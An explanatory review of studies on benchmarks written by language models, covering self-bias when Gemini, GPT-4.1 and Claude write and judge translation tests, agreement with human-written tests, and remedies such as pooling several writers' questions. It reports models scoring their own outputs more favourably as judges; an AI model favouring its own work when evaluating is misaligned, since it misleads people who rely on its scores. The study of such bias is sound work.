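Translations and chat replies have no single correct answer, so a model often judges them. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google and ETH Zurich, tested what happens when the same model writes the test and judges the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages (Bemba, Luo, Aymara and Kurdish). All three models translated every text into English, and the model that wrote the text scored the translations from 1 to 6. These scores ranked the models on each text. The table gives the average ranks over the four languages, where lower is better.

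| Model ranked | On Gemini's test | On GPT-4.1's test | On Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Each model ranked first on the test it wrote, but at most one of them can be the best. Claude ranked last on both of the other tests.

Xu and colleagues define self-bias here as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two, so a negative number means the model favours itself. Self-bias is −0.550 for Claude (1.123 − 1.673), −0.261 for Gemini and −0.294 for GPT-4.1.

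This measure depends partly on ties. Without ties, the three ranks on a test would average 2, but here they average between 1.36 and 1.50, presumably because tied translations share the better rank. A judge that gives many equal scores therefore improves every model's rank, including its own. Comparing each rank with the average on the same test corrects for this and gives a self-bias of −0.26 for Gemini, −0.40 for GPT-4.1 and −0.44 for Claude, so all three still favour themselves.

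Xu and colleagues tested the effects of writing and judging separately. They first kept the model-written texts but scored the translations with MetricX-QE, an independent rating program. They then had the models judge translations of human-written texts.

| What the model does | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Judges the translations only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
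| Does both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

They conclude that the two biases compound, since all three models showed more self-bias when both writing and judging than when only writing. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed less self-bias when doing both than when only judging. The judging experiment used different texts, so this comparison is rough, but only Claude's results clearly fit the conclusion.

A multiple-choice test needs no judge, so only the bias from writing the test applies to it. In the translation study, this bias must come from the texts themselves rather than from wrong gold answers, because MetricX-QE doesn't use gold answers.

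A model may favour itself because it avoids writing material it can't handle. When the models had to supply a translation with each text, the texts became easier for them to translate. Gemini's average error score on its Bemba texts fell from 8.49 to 2.73, though Claude's fell only from 4.07 to 3.89. A model that has to supply a gold answer with every question may similarly avoid questions it can't answer. But this is only part of the explanation, because all three models still favoured themselves when they wrote texts without translations.

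Xu and colleagues put more weight on repetitive writing as an explanation. In Bemba and Aymara, 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT-4.1's got stuck repeating phrases, while none of Claude's did. A model may be better than its rivals at making sense of its own odd text. Claude's low bias from writing fits this explanation, but GPT-4.1 had more of this bias than Gemini even though far fewer of its texts were repetitive.

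The effect was weaker in languages the models handle better. Gemini showed no self-bias on Kurdish (0.005). Xu and colleagues attribute this to Kurdish being better represented in training data than the other three languages. When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias ranged from −0.15 to 0.14, with no consistent direction.

On Chinese-to-English translation, each model still gave itself the highest average score, but by no more than 0.05 points on the 1-to-6 scale. Two of the judges gave nearly all the translations close to full marks, which left little room for a model to favour itself, so this result doesn't rule out self-bias on harder tasks in major languages. In a separate test with chat prompts, Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias in English and Korean, but GPT-4.1's was −0.205 in English, −0.208 in Korean and −0.218 in Bemba. Part of this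 may be leniency, because GPT-4.1's test also ranked the other two models better than their rivals' tests did.

Self-bias matters less when the models under test differ widely in performance. The three writers also ranked three open models on Bemba, and all put Gemma 3 27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 32B third.

### Agreement with human-written tests

The most impressive agreement comes from BenchMaker. With GPT-4o mini as the writer, Yuan and colleagues found that twelve models' scores on the generated questions correlated with their scores on MMLU-Pro (0.967), HellaSwag (0.958) and MATH (0.935). These Pearson correlations measure how close the pairs of scores are to a straight line. A simple prompt without BenchMaker's extra steps gave 0.850, 0.821 and 0.687, respectively.

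GPT-4o mini was not one of the twelve solvers, so its self-bias couldn't affect the result. The solvers also differed so widely in ability that almost any reasonable test would rank Qwen-Plus above small models such as Phi-2 and a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters.

Gill and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion after having GPT-4 Turbo recreate two reading tests. They compared seven models, including GPT-4 Turbo, on the original and generated versions. All seven did significantly better on the generated numerical test than on the original. Most also did better on the generated negation test, though Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B did worse on some measures. The models also ranked differently on the generated negation test than on the original.

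People supplied the gold answers, so wrong answers by GPT-4 Turbo can't explain the new order. Three annotators answered each generated question, and the team kept only questions on which at least two agreed. The 1,242 answers cost $1,744, or about $4.20 per question. The order may have changed because the generated questions tested a somewhat different skill, or because some models were so close that a different sample of questions was enough to reorder them.

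The generated versions may have looked easier partly because they had fewer faulty questions. In a small comparison, language-technology researchers judged 64.5% of the generated negation questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the originals.

The high correlation for BenchMaker and the changed order on the negation test are compatible. Suppose five models score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 82 on a human-written test and 25, 45, 62, 84 and 81 on a generated one. The Pearson correlation is 0.997, but a different model comes first on each test.

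More generally, suppose each test measures a model's true ability plus a deviation specific to that model and test. If the deviations are independent and equally large on both tests, the expected correlation is:

r = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

Here σ is the spread of true ability among the models and τ is the spread of the deviations, both measured as standard deviations. With τ at 4 points, r is 0.96 for a group with a spread of 20 points but only 0.50 for a group with a spread of 4 points, even though the tests are equally good in both cases. Two models whose true abilities differ by 2 points would come out in a different order on the two tests about 46% of the time, even in the group where r is 0.96.

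The *SILENCER* results fit this pattern. Its reference group has 16 models, including many strong ones such as GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 70B, and BenchMaker's correlations were only 0.682 for MMLU-Pro, 0.648 for HellaSwag and 0.786 for MATH. The narrower range of ability is probably not the only reason, since the tests also had 50 items per subtopic instead of 500, seven models took turns as the writer, and the writers could be among the solvers.

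A high rank correlation can also hide self-bias. If a test moves its writer from fourth place to first among twelve models and leaves the others in order, Spearman's rho is still 0.958. It therefore helps to report how many pairs of models are in the right order. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether AI can predict the effects of changing a company, reports both figures. Its ranking of twelve models had a rank correlation of 0.92 with their ranking on real changes, but only 89% of pairs were in the right order, so about seven of the 66 were wrong.

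Agreement also depends heavily on which model writes the questions. Majurski and Matuszek had 13 models each write multiple-choice questions from the same documents, then compared how each test ranked the 13 models with how human-written questions ranked them. The rank correlation ranged from 0.25 when Llama 3.2 3B wrote the test to 0.92 when Llama 4 Maverick did. Maverick had also converted the human questions to multiple choice, which might have made the two tests more alike, but the results barely changed when other models did the conversion.

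GPT-4.1 mini did poorly for a different reason. Its questions were so long and detailed that nearly every model scored close to 100%. The Pearson correlation was 0.28 because the scores hardly differed. Majurski and Matuszek suspect that extra detail makes a question easier by giving the solver helpful context. The detail may also give away part of the answer.

When gpt-oss-120b wrote questions from textbooks to replace six subjects of MMLU-Pro, the rank correlation between models' scores on the new and original questions was 0.83. That is good agreement for questions on different topics, but well below the perfect match that *YourBench* found with eight models on its version of MMLU.

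Results from only a handful of models are weak evidence. *SynthDocBench* (2026), a test with questions about synthetic reports, has a rank correlation of 0.657 with the existing benchmark MMLongBench-Doc over six models. Two unrelated rankings of six models would agree at least this well about 9% of the time. The paper presents the imperfect match as evidence that the new test measures something extra, but noise or faulty questions would also produce an imperfect match.

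Two tests built from real material don't agree perfectly either. *SHELF* (2026) uses models that turn text into numbers to compare a synthetic test of classifying library material by subject with two natural collections. The correlation between the two natural collections was 0.958. With a smaller group of models, the synthetic test's rank correlations with those collections were 0.877 and 0.777. *SHELF* cautions that the difference may be due to chance.

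If some models were trained on MMLU-Pro, a new test that ranks models by ability should produce a different ranking. The contamination found in the *SILENCER* experiment may therefore be another reason for its lower correlations.

### Do the remedies work?

Yuan and colleagues designed *SILENCER* to reduce self-bias by having several models write the test together. It has five steps:

1. Each writer sees the lists of topics that all the writers proposed and combines the best ones.
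2. Each writer produces its own questions and answers from the combined list.
3. A randomly chosen writer rewords each question.
4. All the writers answer each question, and its original writer compares their reasoning and settles the gold answer.
5. A program pools the questions, taking more from writers whose tests rank models much as the pool does.

The average Pearson correlation with human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833 across two generators and three subjects. The table shows how much each stage contributed when BenchMaker was the generator, averaged over the three subjects.

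| Version | Self-bias | Correlation with human-written test |
|---|---|---|
| One writer | 0.104 | 0.705 |
| With shared topics, rewording and corrected answers | 0.082 | 0.738 |
| With equal pooling of several writers' questions | 0.016 | 0.833 |
| With weighted pooling | 0.007 | 0.862 |

Pooling questions from several writers removes most of the self-bias. This is partly dilution, because a model that wrote a third of the questions benefits from its own errors on only that third. If each writer's self-bias is 0.10, dilution alone would reduce it to 0.033 with three writers and 0.014 with seven. The measured values were 0.031 and 0.008. With seven writers, the bias is lower than dilution alone would produce, perhaps because each writer is at a disadvantage on the other writers' questions.

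Rewording alone had little effect on self-bias, which fell from 0.121 to 0.107 in mathematics but stayed at 0.11 in common-sense reasoning. This is consistent with style being the smallest source of the bias.

Correcting the answers reduced self-bias in mathematics by only 8%, although wrong answers account for the largest part of it, probably because most of the wrong answers remained. According to o3-mini, the share of wrong gold answers fell from 12.3% to 10.8%, so the writers fixed about an eighth of them. If wrong answers cause 67% of self-bias, fixing an eighth of them should reduce it by about 8%, as observed.

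Weighted pooling starts with equal weights and scores each model on the whole pool. It then gives more weight to writers whose tests produce similar results, and repeats this until the weights settle. This works if the writers' biases differ. If most of them share an error, the results from a writer that avoids it will differ from the pool's, and that writer may lose weight. The weights raised the correlation only from 0.909 to 0.912 with three writers, but from 0.937 to 0.955 with seven. The procedure uses about 30% more tokens than the original generators.

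Pooling questions from several models may also protect a developer from choosing a bad writer. In Majurski and Matuszek's experiment, a mixture of questions from five models had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the human-written multiple-choice questions, slightly below the best single writer but above the other twelve. But on open-ended questions the mixture reached only 0.61, while Gemma 3 27B alone reached 0.85.

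For translation, Xu and colleagues tried making the texts more varied by keeping only the 50 of each writer's 200 texts that were least similar to the rest. The table compares self-bias on these 50 texts with self-bias on 50 random ones, for Bemba and Aymara.

| Judge | Texts | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-QE | Random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| MetricX-QE | Most varied | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |
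| The writer | Random | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| The writer | Most varied | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

With the independent judge, varied texts reduced self-bias by less than a fifth for Gemini and GPT-4.1 and removed it for Claude. When the writer was also the judge, only Gemini's self-bias fell noticeably. For Claude, changing the judge made far more difference than changing the texts, so a developer should first make sure the writer doesn't mark its own test.

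A developer can also record which model wrote each item and, when comparing two models, leave out the items that either of them wrote. If seven models each contributed 100 items, a comparison of two of them would use the other 500. This removes the direct advantage instead of diluting it, but the remaining items may still favour a model that shares errors with their writers, such as another model from the same company.
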